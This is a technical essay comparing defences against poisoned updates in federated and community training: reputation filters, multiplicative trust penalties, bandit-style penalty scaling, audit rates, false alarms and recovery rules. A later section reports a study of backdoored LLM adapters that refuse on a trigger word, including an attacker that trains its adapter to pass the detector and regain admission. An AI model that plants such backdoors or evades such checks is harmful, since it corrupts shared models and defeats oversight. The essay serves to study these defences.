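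M-Krum produces false alarms partly because it keeps 13 of 20 updates and rejects the other seven in every round, whether or not anyone is cheating. If six are malicious and it finds them all, it still rejects one honest update in 14, or 7%. If none are malicious, it rejects seven in 20, or 35%, which is the rate Bouchiha and Blanc measured in that case. Their backdoor attackers were active for only about 20 rounds, so in the remaining rounds most of the updates it rejected were probably honest. They found that M-Krum's false-alarm rate rose from 7% to 26% when the attack began at round 60 rather than at the start, and suggest that attackers had more time to blend in. The fixed number of rejections would also account for much of the rise.

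Bouchiha and Blanc then used these rates to simulate reputation scores, rather than recording reputations during training. In each simulated round, a malicious worker passed the filter with probability 1 − d and an honest one with probability 1 − u, and each worker's reputation moved towards its result. The score also included a smaller term for how close an update was to the others. They report the separation (the average honest reputation minus the average malicious one) under a backdoor attack called A3FL.

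For M-Krum, the separation is about 0.68 in the paper's text and 0.70 to 0.73 in its results table. The discrepancy is much larger for AutoDFL, where malicious reputations reach about 0.85 in the text but no more than 0.42 in the table. The table is more believable, because it shows malicious workers ending at only 0.76 even under DeepSight, a filter that caught no attackers. A filter that catches some attackers should not leave them with higher reputations than one that catches none.

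DeepSight still shows a separation of 0.21, which cannot come from detection, so some of M-Krum's 0.7 may not come from detection either. The simulation gives every honest worker the same chance of a false alarm in each round. In practice, a filter may repeatedly reject the same few workers because their data is unusual. An average false-alarm rate of 25% could mean that each honest worker is rejected in a quarter of the rounds, or that a quarter of the honest workers are rejected in every round.

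Filters need little computation and no access to the training data, but they must compare several updates, and sequential community training produces only one per step. Detection may also weaken as the group grows. When Bouchiha and Blanc increased the number of workers from 20 to 100, R2-NNM's detection rate fell from 96% to 86%.

### Who reaches the verdict

Some detection methods rely on a source the trainers cannot influence, such as the owner's own computation or sealed hardware. When the owner repeats a step, the result of the comparison is the same whether 10 or 90 of 100 trainers are malicious. Other methods rely on the participants themselves. Gupta and Vaidya's workers vote on the right gradient, Assumpcao and Villas' clients report the losses, and M-Krum scores each update by its distance from the rest. With these methods, enough malicious participants acting together can get their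 own updates accepted and honest ones flagged as malicious.

An external verdict is harder to manipulate but may still be wrong. AutoDFL can use validation data supplied by the party commissioning the training, so workers can't change the standard, but it still missed most of the backdoor attackers in the traffic-sign test. Some systems' verdicts are only partly external. In Su and colleagues' system, anyone with suitable hardware can repeat the disputed steps, but a committee vote decides the official result, which is reliable only while most of the committee is honest.

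A scheme can replace a vote with a check by the owner, or the reverse. Gupta and Vaidya mention a variant in which the owner computes the gradients for a check itself, which removes the need for a vote but gives the owner more work. Seddik and colleagues suggest the opposite change for future versions of their scheme. Their owner does all the checking and is therefore a single point of failure, so they propose handing verification to the community through a consensus protocol. The penalties would then depend on a vote among the trainers who are subject to them, and a malicious majority could penalize honest trainers.

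## How multiplicative penalties shrink malicious influence

The idea of multiplying a weight by a fixed factor after each error is older than collaborative training. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, considered a forecaster that makes a series of yes-or-no predictions using a pool of prediction algorithms, without knowing which of them are any good. Each algorithm starts with a weight of 1. The forecaster gives the answer with the greater total weight behind it, then learns the correct answer. If the forecaster was wrong, it multiplies the weight of every algorithm that was also wrong by a factor β, which corresponds to 1 − S in the trust-weight scheme. As long as β is above zero, no single error eliminates an algorithm.

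The randomised version of the algorithm is closer to trainer selection. The forecaster picks one adviser at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows its advice. After every prediction, right or wrong, the forecaster cuts the weight of every adviser that was wrong.

### The bound on mistakes

Littlestone and Warmuth bound the forecaster's mistakes by tracking the total weight. Suppose that f of the n advisers are unreliable and the other n − f never err. Let F(t) be the share of the total weight that belongs to advisers who are wrong in round t. The forecaster picks by weight, so F(t) is also the probability that it makes a mistake in that round. Every wrong adviser then loses a fraction S of its weight, so the total weight W becomes

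W(t+1) = W(t) · (1 − S·F(t))

Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), the total after any number of rounds is at most n·e^(−S·M), where M is the sum of all the F(t), or the expected number of mistakes. The reliable advisers keep their full weight, so the total can never drop below n − f. Therefore n − f ≤ n·e^(−S·M), which rearranges to

M ≤ ln(n/(n − f)) / S

With half the advisers unreliable and S = 0.2, the forecaster makes at most about 3.5 mistakes on average, however many rounds there are. With 90% unreliable, the bound is 11.5. It depends on the fraction of advisers who are unreliable, not on the total number of advisers. The bound is low because the total weight falls a lot in any round where the forecaster is likely to be wrong, and the total can fall only so far.

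The bound is close to the actual expected number of mistakes when unreliable advisers err every time. In the case where half are unreliable, that number is about 3.4, and the unreliable advisers' share of the weight drops from 50% to 1% in 20 rounds. Picking an adviser at random also limits mistakes. Littlestone and Warmuth's bound for following the weighted vote instead is 6.6 mistakes, because an opponent who controls slightly more than half the weight can always make the vote wrong.

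### Learning only about the scheduled trainer

If advisers are trainers and a mistake is a poisoned step, 3.5 malicious steps in a whole training run would be an excellent result. But the proof requires the forecaster to see every adviser's error in every round, even if it did not follow that adviser. In community training, trainers that the owner does not schedule produce nothing to check, so their weights stay the same. Asking all 100 trainers to do every step would provide the missing information, but it would take 100 times the computation.

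Unlike learning from expert advice, a bandit problem reveals only the loss of the chosen option. A gambler who plays one of several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", sees what that machine pays but not what the others would have paid. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a set of lecture notes, points out that the usual exponential-weights method cannot be applied directly to bandit problems because it needs the losses of all the options.

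Audits in community training are also sparse and imperfect, but this does much less harm. Suppose the owner could test every malicious trainer at every step, scheduled or not, but caught each one with a probability of only v·d = 0.09. Each would lose an average of 1.8% of its weight per step, and the total-weight argument would bound the number of malicious steps at ln(n/(n − f))/(v·d·S), or about 39. After 1,000 steps, the average malicious weight would be about a hundred-millionth of its starting value.

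When the owner can catch only the scheduled trainer, each penalty lengthens the expected wait for the next. With 100 trainers of equal weight, an attacker who always poisons receives its first penalty after an average of 100/0.09, or about 1,100, steps. With S = 0.2, that penalty reduces its weight to 0.8, so it is scheduled less often and the expected wait for the next penalty grows by a quarter. After ten penalties, the wait is about nine times as long as the first. The total weight also falls, which shortens these waits, but by no more than half if half the trainers are honest.

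### Why the decline follows 1/t

The rate at which malicious influence declines can be derived from Seddik and colleagues' rules, though they do not state it. The easiest quantity to follow is 1/w, where w is a trainer's weight. Let g be the trainer's flag rate, the chance that it is penalized in a step for which the owner has scheduled it. For a malicious trainer that always poisons, g = v·d.

At any step, the owner schedules and penalises the trainer with probability g·w/W. If that happens, 1/w rises to 1/((1 − S)·w), an increase of (1/w)·S/(1 − S). Multiplying the probability by the increase gives

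expected rise of 1/w per step = (g/W) · S/(1 − S)

The weight w cancels out exactly because a lightly weighted trainer gets fewer penalties, but each one raises 1/w by more. The same identity holds for an honest trainer, whose flag rate is v·u. With g = 0.09, S = 0.2 and a total weight of 100, 1/w rises by an average of 0.000225 per step. The rate approaches 0.00045 as the total weight nears 50 but never exceeds it, so 1/w grows roughly linearly and w shrinks roughly as 1/t rather than exponentially.

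Finding p requires the combined malicious weight over the whole run, including the early part when the total is still changing. A good approximation treats all malicious trainers as having the same weight w and penalties as a smooth drain on it. The total weight is then W = f·w + n − f. In one step, each malicious trainer has a chance w/W of being selected and a chance v·d of being caught if selected, and it loses S·w if caught. Its expected loss is therefore

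v·d·S·w²/W

If the owner could test everyone at every step, the loss would be v·d·S·w, in proportion to the weight, and the decline would be exponential. The extra factor w/W is the chance of selection, and it is what slows the decline. Adding up the steps needed to bring the weight from 1 down to w gives

f·ln(1/w) + (n − f)·(1/w − 1) ≈ v·d·S·t

Late in training, w is small and the term in 1/w dominates. Then w ≈ (n − f)/(v·d·S·t), and the malicious selection probability is

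p ≈ f/(v·d·S·t)

Halving p therefore takes twice as many steps in total. Doubling the audit rate would halve it too.

### Worked numbers

Seddik and colleagues' experiments use n = 100, f = 50, v = 0.1, d = 0.9 and S = 0.2. The calculation below also assumes that malicious trainers poison every step they get and that there are no false alarms.

| Steps | p | Malicious steps so far | Malicious steps without penalties |
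|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.45 to 0.46 | about 480 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 to 0.23 | about 3,300 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 to 0.03 | about 9,000 | 50,000 |

The higher value of p in each range comes from the smooth approximation, which ignores the differences that build up between malicious trainers because the owner happens to catch some more often than others. The lower value comes from the identity for 1/w, which accounts for discrete penalties and amounts to replacing S with S/(1 − S), or 0.25, in the formula. This value is too low because a few heavily penalised trainers pull up the average of 1/w. The true figure is between the two, about 0.22 after 10,000 steps.

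A rough count confirms the number of malicious steps. By step 10,000, each malicious trainer has received about six penalties, which makes 300 in all. The owner catches 9% of poisoned updates, or about one in 11, so 300 penalties correspond to about 3,300 malicious steps. Around 3,000 of those poisoned updates have entered the model. The penalties have prevented only a third of the malicious steps that would have happened without them.

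With fewer attackers, p falls to a low value sooner, but the share of their steps that the scheme prevents is not much larger. If 10 of the 100 trainers are malicious, p starts at 10% and falls to about 4% after 10,000 steps. The attackers still take almost 600 of those steps, compared with 1,000 without penalties.

Community size also matters, unlike in Littlestone and Warmuth's bound. If the malicious fraction stays at one half, 1,000 trainers need ten times as many steps as 100 to reach the same p, because the owner has to catch each attacker separately. With ten trainers, five of them malicious, p would fall to about 0.22 in 1,000 steps.

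Late in training, however, the formula for p no longer depends on the number of honest trainers. With fewer honest trainers, each malicious one gets more turns, but the owner also gets more chances to catch it. This independence holds only once p is well below its starting value, which takes longer in a community with many honest trainers.

### What the limit means for a finite run

Seddik and colleagues' paper gives a theoretical guarantee that total malicious weight, and p with it, tends to zero as training continues. This is correct for attackers who always poison, because a trainer whose weight stayed above some positive level would keep getting turns, and the audits would eventually catch it again.

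The guarantee, though, is about an endless run, with no bound on how many steps p takes to become small. With S below 1, a penalty never reduces a weight to zero, so p is still positive when any real training run ends. At the settings above, reducing p to 1% takes between 230,000 and 285,000 steps, while Seddik and colleagues' experiments last 1,000 and 10,000 steps.

The limit also does not cap the number of malicious steps. The attackers' share of steps shrinks as 1/t, but the sum of 1/t over all steps grows without bound, though slowly. Each tenfold increase in the length of the run adds roughly 6,000 malicious steps. Attackers can therefore keep poisoning the model for as long as training continues, which matters if the backdoor can survive the longer gaps between malicious steps.

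The paper also reports simulations of up to 1,000 steps, starting from p = 0.5, in which auditing a tenth of the steps makes the attack's success probability collapse. Seddik and colleagues present this as direct confirmation of the limit. With 100 separately weighted trainers and the experimental settings, however, p would still be about 0.46 at step 1,000. If the simulation instead kept a single weight for the whole malicious group, so that catching one attacker penalised them all, p would be about 0.05 by then. The description of the simulation does not give the number of trainers, so it is unclear how much of the collapse comes from penalties.

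### Making penalties larger for rarely scheduled trainers

Bandit algorithms can compensate for the missing observations. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) studies a gambler choosing among K slot machines whose payoffs an adversary may have set. In the paper's algorithm, Exp3, the gambler divides each payoff by the probability with which it chose that machine. If that probability was 1%, the payoff is multiplied by 100, to make up for the 99 times in 100 that the gambler would not have seen that machine's payoff.

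This estimate is correct on average. *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (2026) gives the short proof for losses instead of payoffs. If option i has probability P(i) and would cause a loss of ℓ(i), the gambler records ℓ(i)/P(i) if it chooses that option and zero otherwise. The expected recorded loss is P(i)·ℓ(i)/P(i) + (1 − P(i))·0 = ℓ(i). *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes this estimate as one of the two ideas behind Exp3, along with exponential weights.

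The version with losses, which Sato and Ito (2025) use in *Fast EXP3 Algorithms*, is easy to adapt to trust weights. After choosing option i and seeing its loss, the algorithm multiplies its weight by

exp(−η·ℓ(i)/P(i))

where η sets the overall severity. For trainers, the loss would be 1 if the owner catches a poisoned update and 0 otherwise. With 100 equally weighted trainers, P(i) is 0.01 at the start, and η = 0.00223 gives a first penalty of 20%, the same as S = 0.2. Later penalties are harsher. A trainer whose weight is 0.1 when the total is 60 has a selection chance of 1 in 600, and if caught it loses 74% of what it has left.

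A malicious trainer's chance of being scheduled and caught is P(i)·v·d, and when it is caught, the logarithm of its weight falls by η/P(i). Multiplying the two gives an average fall of v·d·η, which does not depend on P(i). The weight therefore declines exponentially, but only in the sense that its logarithm falls at a steady average rate. Because the algorithm cannot penalise a trainer it has not drawn, a lightly weighted attacker keeps its weight through a long wait and then loses almost all of it at once.

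Even so, this requires many fewer penalties over a long run. If the owner penalises the 50 malicious trainers at about the same pace, eight penalties each reduce their weights to about a thousandth of their starting values. With a fixed 20% reduction, each trainer would need about 30 penalties. At 11 malicious steps per penalty, the attackers would get about 4,400 turns before their weights fell that far, instead of more than 16,000.

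Multiplicative penalties help less in a short run. Sato and Ito show that a single loss can remove at most a fraction η of the total weight, however severe it is for the penalized trainer. With η = 0.00223, removing the malicious half of the weight takes at least 310 penalties, or about 3,400 malicious steps. A larger η would speed this up but make every penalty more severe, including those against honest trainers. For a run of 10,000 steps with 100 options, the formula for η in *Regret Analysis* gives 0.0030 and a first penalty of 26%.

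Dividing by small probabilities also makes the method volatile. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) notes that the estimated losses can become very large. In a trust scheme, one detection would in effect exclude a trainer whose weight had fallen to 0.01, even if it was a false alarm about an honest trainer.

Auer and colleagues limit the size of the estimates by reserving a fraction γ of the draws for a uniform choice among all options, so that the gambler does not give up on a good machine after a few poor payoffs. Applied to trainers, this would put a floor under p. With γ = 0.05 and half the trainers malicious, p could never fall below 2.5%, and a run of 100,000 steps would include at least 2,500 malicious ones. Sato and Ito's version has no such reserve. When weights can only fall, a rarely chosen option gains a larger share as the others incur losses.

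### How much Exp3's guarantee is worth here

Exp3 has a guaranteed bound on regret, the difference between the gambler's total loss and that of the best single option. In the trust-weight setting, an honest trainer has no losses, so regret is the number of poisoned updates that the owner catches. Sato and Ito give the bound as √2·√(T·K·ln K) for T rounds and K options, which is about 3,000 for 10,000 steps and 100 trainers.

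*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that seeing only one option's loss, instead of all of them, increases the regret bound by a factor of √K, which is 10 for 100 trainers. Auer and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can keep worst-case regret growing more slowly than √(K·T), so a better update rule could not remove most of this increase.

With Seddik and colleagues' settings, the guarantee has no practical use. The owner catches only 9% of poisoned updates, and the guarantee limits only those. A limit of 3,000 caught updates corresponds to about 34,000 poisoned ones, more than three times the number of steps in the run. The bound would be lower than the number of malicious steps without penalties only in runs of more than about 450,000 steps.

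Exp3's worst-case guarantee is this loose partly because it has to cover any pattern of losses, including one in which the best option is hard to tell from the others. Honest trainers that never fail a check are a much easier case. Exp3 is therefore worth borrowing from for the way it scales penalties, not for this guarantee.

An owner whose audits take longer than a training step can still use the method. The algorithm in *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* divides each loss by the probability the option had when it was drawn, adds up these scaled losses over a batch of rounds, and applies them at the end. A malicious trainer keeps its old weight until the batch ends.

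### Auditing lightly weighted trainers more often

The owner can also keep the penalty fixed and check low-weight trainers more often, much as Gupta and Vaidya suggest for unreliable workers. To cancel the effect of rarer selection, the audit rate has to rise as the chance of selection falls:

v(i) = v/(n·P(i))

up to a maximum of 1. At the start, P(i) is 1/n and everyone faces the ordinary rate v. A trainer with half the average chance of selection faces twice that rate. Its chance of being scheduled and audited in a given step stays at v/n whatever its weight, so an attacker that always poisons has the same chance, v·d/n, of a penalty at every step.

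Its weight then declines exponentially. After 10,000 steps at the settings above, p is about 14%, compared with 22% under uniform audits, and p reaches 5% after roughly 17,000 steps instead of 47,000 to 58,000. The argument from total weight also applies again, because every malicious trainer now has the same chance of a penalty in each step, regardless of how often it is scheduled. This argument bounds the number of malicious steps over the whole run by n·ln(n/(n − f))/(v·d·S), or about 3,850.

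The bound holds only until the audit rate reaches its maximum. With v = 0.1, this happens when a trainer's chance of selection falls to a tenth of its starting value. From then on, the owner checks every step the trainer does, and the chance of selection again declines as 1/t, but ten times faster than it would with a fixed audit rate of 0.1. Making the run ten times longer then adds about 600 malicious steps instead of about 6,000.

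The rule moves audits from trainers with high weights to trainers with low ones without requiring more audits overall. The expected share of audited steps is the sum of P(i)·v(i) over all trainers. Each term equals v/n, so the total stays at v until some trainers reach the maximum audit probability, and then falls. On average, the rule lowers the logarithm of a malicious weight at the same rate as the Exp3 penalty with η = 0.00223, but it does so through many small penalties instead of a few very large ones, so the outcome depends less on luck.

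The drawback is that trusted trainers are checked less often. As the total weight falls from 100 towards 50, an honest trainer's chance of selection doubles and its audit rate drops from 10% to 5%. If a trainer with a clean record turned malicious at that point, its poisoned update would have a 95.5% chance of escaping detection instead of 91%.

The owner can avoid this by never letting an audit rate fall below v. In the example, the share of audited steps would then rise gradually from 10% towards 15%, and the computation used for auditing would rise from 3% of the training computation to at most 4.5%.

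## False alarms, recovery and outright exclusion

Malicious influence declines slowly at a penalty of S = 0.2 because the owner has to catch each attacker many times, whereas outright exclusion (S = 1) requires catching each attacker only once. The penalty rule of Seddik and colleagues allows any S from 0 to 1, but their experiments use only 0.2 and assume no false alarms, so they don't show how harsh the penalty should be. The right penalty depends mostly on how often the owner wrongly flags honest trainers and whether those trainers can regain lost weight.

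### Exclusion after one failed check

With the settings used so far (n = 100, f = 50, v = 0.1, d = 0.9), an attacker that always poisons has a 9% chance of exclusion each turn, so it gets about 11 turns on average. The 50 attackers together get about 50/0.09, or 556 turns, no matter how long training lasts. In general, exclusion limits the expected number of malicious steps to f/(v·d), while partial penalties set no such limit.

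The time this takes depends on how often the owner schedules the remaining attackers. If m of them are left and all 50 honest trainers are still present, a step removes an attacker with probability 0.09·m/(m + 50). Adding up the waits from 50 attackers down to one gives

(49 + 50·ln 50) / 0.09 ≈ 2,700 steps

After that, fewer than one attacker remains on average, and the group has had about 540 turns. The table compares this with a 20% penalty. The first two rows assume no false alarms.

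| After 2,700 steps | S = 1 | S = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious selection probability, p | 2% | 38% |
| Malicious steps so far | about 540 | about 1,200 |
| Honest weight lost if u = 1% | 4% (two trainers) | 0.6% |
| Honest weight lost if u = 10% | 43% (about 22 trainers) | 6% |

The highest false-alarm rate that Su and colleagues measured for checks by recomputation was close to 1%. At a rate of 1%, losing two honest trainers seems a small loss, worth accepting to remove nearly all the attackers.

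The owner keeps auditing after the attackers have gone, however, so it continues to exclude honest trainers. By step 10,000, exclusion at u = 1% would have removed about nine honest trainers. At u = 10%, the owner would run out of trainers at around step 5,600.

The data is shared in community training, so the owner can lose nine of 50 honest trainers and still train the same model. In federated learning, excluding a participant also removes their data.

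An owner who finds exclusion too harsh could wait for a second failed check. This doubles the limit on malicious steps to about 1,100, still a third of the 3,300 that attackers get in 10,000 steps at S = 0.2. At u = 1%, the expected number of honest trainers excluded over those 10,000 steps falls from nine to fewer than one. At u = 10%, more than half of the honest trainers would still be excluded. Raising S to 0.5 is another compromise, which would leave p at about 9% after 10,000 steps, compared with 22% at S = 0.2, and reduce the number of malicious steps to about 2,000.

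### A floor under the malicious share

Partial penalties never remove an honest trainer completely, but false alarms stop p from falling to zero. By the identity for 1/w, the average rise in 1/w per step is proportional to a trainer's flag rate, so it is d/u times as large for an attacker that always poisons as for an honest trainer. Over a very long run, the starting weights cease to matter, and an attacker's weight tends on average to u/d times that of an honest trainer. The malicious selection probability then levels off near

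p ≈ f·u / (f·u + (n − f)·d)

With half the trainers malicious and d = 0.9, this floor is 1.1% at u = 1% and 10% at u = 10%. With 10 malicious trainers out of 100, it is 0.12% and 1.2%, respectively.

At the floor, attackers and honest trainers lose weight at the same relative rate. An attacker is more likely to fail a check, but the owner schedules it rarely enough to offset this.

The following values of p use the smooth approximation from the previous section, with 50 attackers and S = 0.2.

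| Steps | u = 0 | u = 1% | u = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 23% | 23% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 2.9% | 3.5% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 1.1% | 10% |

Seddik and colleagues' claim that p tends to zero depends on their assumption of no false alarms. With a small u, dropping that assumption would hardly change what happens over the length of their experiments, because the floor matters only in runs far longer than 10,000 steps.

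The floor does not depend on v or S, so more audits or harsher partial penalties bring p down to it sooner but cannot lower it. Only a smaller u/d lowers the floor. If a stricter standard of proof cuts u from 10% to 5% and d from 0.9 to 0.6, attackers keep their weight for longer, but the floor drops from 10% to 7.7%. The stricter standard is therefore better only for long runs.

If u is greater than d, the penalties help the attackers. In the traffic-sign backdoor test, AutoDFL, the performance-based check in Bouchiha and Blanc's tests, had a d of 18.3% and a u of 30.8%. With six malicious workers out of 20, multiplicative penalties would raise p from 30% towards 42%. M-Krum's rates in the same test would lower it to about 10%. SSMTD, a filter that compares each update with a reference model, caught 98% of attackers but rejected 47% of honest updates, so p could not fall below 17%.

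### Why honest data sets off alarms

Recomputation gives the same verdict whatever the data looks like, because the owner and the trainer use the same batch. Checks that compare participants with one another rely on honest participants producing similar updates. *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) studies a setting where they do, because every good machine estimates the same gradient from random samples. Averaged over T steps, a good machine's gradients should lie within roughly 1/√T of the true average, so the owner can safely declare a machine malicious if its average lies further away. This tolerance shrinks from about 0.1 over 100 steps to about 0.01 over 10,000.

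This reasoning fails for a hospital with unusual patients, because its data produces a different gradient from everyone else's. Averaging over more steps removes the random noise but not that difference. As the tolerance shrinks, the rule will eventually flag the hospital as malicious, with growing confidence.

According to the survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), when honest updates vary widely, a defence may reject useful updates from clients with minority data or accept malicious ones that resemble honest outliers. So u can rise while d falls. Li (2023) found in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* that some robust averaging rules fail on unevenly distributed data even without malicious clients.

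*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* contains a more direct measurement. Participants fine-tune a language model by training adapters, small sets of weights added to a fixed model, and send them to their neighbours. To test an adapter, the recipient gives the model prompts containing an example in which a random trigger word leads to a refusal, then counts how often the model copies the refusal. A backdoored model copies it much more often than a clean one, and a rate above 25% counts as suspicious.

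In a single run with eight participants, the experimenters tested five trigger words on evenly and very unevenly distributed data. On average, uneven data raised an honest participant's refusal rate from 9% to 13% and lowered the attacker's from 79% to 50%. Both rates stayed on the correct side of the threshold, but the gap between them shrank by almost half. With one of the trigger words, the honest participant's refusal rate reached 20%.

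*TinyGuard* (2026), however, reports similar detection precision, the share of flagged clients that are malicious, at two levels of data unevenness. For an attack that reverses the sign of updates, precision was 0.81 on very uneven data and 0.80 on moderately uneven data. The paper suggests that malicious updates stand out more when honest ones vary more. A difference of 0.01 is weak evidence for that, though the result is evidence against a large loss of precision. Sign reversal is also a crude attack, and about one flag in five still falls on an honest client.

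Bouchiha and Blanc also found little difference between even and uneven data for most of their filters. On one image dataset, M-Krum's false-alarm rate under the Neurotoxin backdoor attack was 25.6% in both cases. That rate could hardly have changed, because M-Krum rejects a fixed number of updates each round. Uneven data could still change which honest workers it rejects, but the average doesn't show that.

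AutoDFL, which measures performance, was more sensitive to uneven data. On the same dataset and attack, uneven data lowered its detection rate from 86% to 49% and raised its false-alarm rate from 26% to 29%.

False alarms that keep hitting the same trainers harm those trainers much more than scattered ones would. Suppose u averages 10%, but is 40% for a quarter of the honest trainers and zero for the rest. At S = 0.2, that quarter would have an average weight of about 0.47 after 10,000 steps, while the other honest trainers would still be at 1. Because most honest trainers keep their full weight, p has no floor. But the affected quarter's weights would fall towards zero along with the attackers', ending up at only 2.25 times an attacker's weight. The same could happen in community training if some volunteers' hardware rounded differently from the auditor's.

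According to *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025), such participants can lose their reputation, access to future tasks, payment and opportunities to collaborate. The paper warns that these losses can discourage honest participants from taking part, so it recommends that developers weigh the harm of excluding a legitimate client against the risk of missing an attacker. For a shared model, that harm should include the loss of the client's data.

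### Letting reputations recover

Assumpcao and Villas let clients recover lost reputation. Their server multiplies a client's reputation by 0.85 after a bad round and by 1.2 after a good one, up to a maximum of 1. One good round more than offsets one bad round, since 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02.

A client below the maximum loses reputation in the long run only if the server judges more than a certain share of its rounds to be bad. If R is the recovery factor, that share is

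ln R / (ln R + ln(1/(1 − S)))

With R = 1.2 and S = 0.15, the break-even share of bad rounds is about 53%. A client with a lower share keeps returning to the maximum reputation, however long training lasts.

This generous recovery makes sense because honest clients share the penalty for any bad round in which they trained. While reputations are still equal, about 45% of the rounds an honest client trains in are bad, compared with all of the attacker's if it always does visible damage. The 53% threshold is between these two rates, but only slightly above the honest clients' rate. With a recovery factor of 1.1, the threshold would be 37%, and honest clients would lose reputation until the server chose the attacker less often.

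The gap between the attacker's reputation (about 0.05) and honest clients' (at least 0.85) and the fall in disruptions that Assumpcao and Villas report as training went on both fit this account. One penalty lowers a client's reputation from the maximum to 0.85, and a second in a row lowers it to 0.72. Honest clients would often have had two bad rounds in a row early in training, so the 0.85 figure probably describes the later rounds.

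A trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values before averaging, roughly matched the method's 80% accuracy, while a median reached only about 60% against the attacker that sent noise. The method's advantage over the trimmed mean is therefore that it works with secure aggregation.

The tests provide less evidence about how the method would cope with several attackers. Assumpcao and Villas chose the two factors by a grid search, trying many combinations, and every attack they report involved one attacker among 12 clients. A larger experiment with 345 clients had no attackers.

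With two attackers among the 12 clients, an honest client would at first share about 73% of its rounds with at least one of them. Everyone's reputation would fall, though the attackers' would fall faster. Honest clients' reputations could recover once the server chose the attackers rarely enough.

With four attackers, that recovery would be impossible. The server draws nine candidates per round and only eight clients are honest, so every draw includes at least one attacker. If attackers report average losses, at least one of them trains in at least two thirds of rounds. Honest clients then share at least 62.5% of their rounds with an attacker, which is above the 53% threshold. Their reputations would keep falling even if the server identified every bad round correctly. A larger recovery factor could prevent this, but the server would still have to discard most of its rounds.

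Younesi and colleagues make the opposite choice in FLARE, where reputation rises more slowly than it falls, so that attackers cannot quickly regain trust. They can do this because the server scores each client separately. They also relax the consistency requirement in early rounds, when honest updates vary a lot. In their example curves, the reputations of honest clients with noisy data dip and recover, while those of malicious clients drop sharply and stay low.

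### Recovery in community training

Adding recovery to Seddik and colleagues' scheme could remove the lower limit on p. Suppose the owner keeps S = 0.2 but multiplies a trainer's weight by 1.1, up to a maximum of 1, whenever it passes an audit. A trainer's weight then falls over time only if it fails more than about 30% of its audits. An honest trainer with u = 10% fails far fewer, so its weight stays close to 1. An attacker that always poisons fails 90%, so its weight falls toward zero, and p again tends to zero. Trainers with a false-alarm rate of 40% would still lose nearly all their weight, as they do without recovery.

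The owner should reward only passed audits, not every step that ends without a penalty. With v = 0.1 and d = 0.9, an attacker that always poisons receives a penalty on only 9% of its turns. If each of the other 91% earned a 10% bonus, the attacker would stay near its full weight.

Recovery also makes the scheme more tolerant of occasional poisoning. An attacker that poisons fewer than a third of its turns fails fewer than 30% of its audits, so it too would keep returning to the maximum. Without recovery, every penalty it received would last. A smaller bonus lowers the threshold, which leaves less room for such attacks but gives less protection to honest trainers whose work often looks suspicious. The best threshold lies above the false-alarm rate of the honest trainers the owner most wants to keep, so the owner needs to know how false-alarm rates vary among trainers, not just the average.

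### Suspension and re-checking

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* uses suspension and scheduled re-checks instead of gradual recovery. In its main experiments, 16 participants each exchanged adapters with three neighbours for 24 rounds, without a central server. One participant was malicious and trained its adapter to refuse any prompt that contained a trigger.

Each recipient ran the refusal test described above and voted with the adapter's other recipients. A further test checked for a memorised refusal. Showing a clean model a particular refusal sentence makes it much more likely to produce that sentence, but showing a backdoored model its target sentence makes little difference because the model is already likely to produce it. The recipient rejected an adapter that failed either test.

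Across two language models and two datasets, the tests caught every poisoned adapter and rejected 0.1% to 4.7% of honest ones. The attack success rate among the attacker's neighbours fell from 48–63% to at most 2.2%. But the tests made each run take three to four times as long.

A rejected adapter is left out of the average for that round, but its sender loses trust only after repeated failures:

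- Two rejections in a row make a neighbour suspected, and the recipient stops using its adapters.
- Three more rejections within the next five rounds lead to ejection. With fewer than three, the neighbour becomes trusted again.
- The recipient re-checks an ejected neighbour every ten rounds. Passing only makes it suspected again, and it must then earn back full trust.

Under these rules, scattered false alarms are very unlikely to lead to ejection. An honest neighbour with an independent 4.7% chance of rejection in each round would have about a 5% chance of becoming suspected at some point in 24 rounds, and then about a 0.1% chance of collecting three more rejections in five rounds. An honest neighbour whose unusual data failed the tests half the time would almost certainly become suspected, and would then have a 50% chance of ejection in each five-round window.

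No honest participant was ejected in any run, so the experiments did not test whether the re-check would bring one back. They did show how the re-check could readmit an attacker that trained its adapter specifically to pass the refusal test. Its neighbours ejected this attacker in round 5, but at the re-check in round 15 it passed the refusal test, scoring between 0% and 17% against a limit of 25%. It stayed out only because it failed the test for a memorised refusal.

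The paper also gives some idea of how much false alarms harm the model. AlignIns, an older detector that the experimenters adapted for comparison, rejected between 34% and 37% of honest adapters, mainly because its cutoff is so tight that it rejects at least one adapter in almost every round. It had the highest error on ordinary text in all four settings, but the increase over a perfect detector was small, for example from 1.485 to 1.506, so the average participant lost little. Participants with rare data may have lost more. The experiments also assigned some training examples to several participants, which would have reduced the harm.

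*Trust-Based Incentive Mechanisms in Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning Systems* (2026) proposes a more graduated system. A participant with a trust score of at least 0.40 can join the next round. One between 0.25 and 0.40 is on probation and can join at most every second round, and one below 0.25 is suspended for two rounds. Participants also pay a deposit and forfeit part of it after repeated failures. The system then caps their trust score for some time, so good behaviour cannot restore it immediately. The tests for each update include similarity to the others, so an honest participant with unusual data could lose money as well as turns.

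Evidence for such rules is limited. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) notes that an earlier framework with trust decay, recovery and participation policies did not test their effect on learning. The 2026 paper's own poisoning experiments do not include rewards or the forfeiting of deposits.

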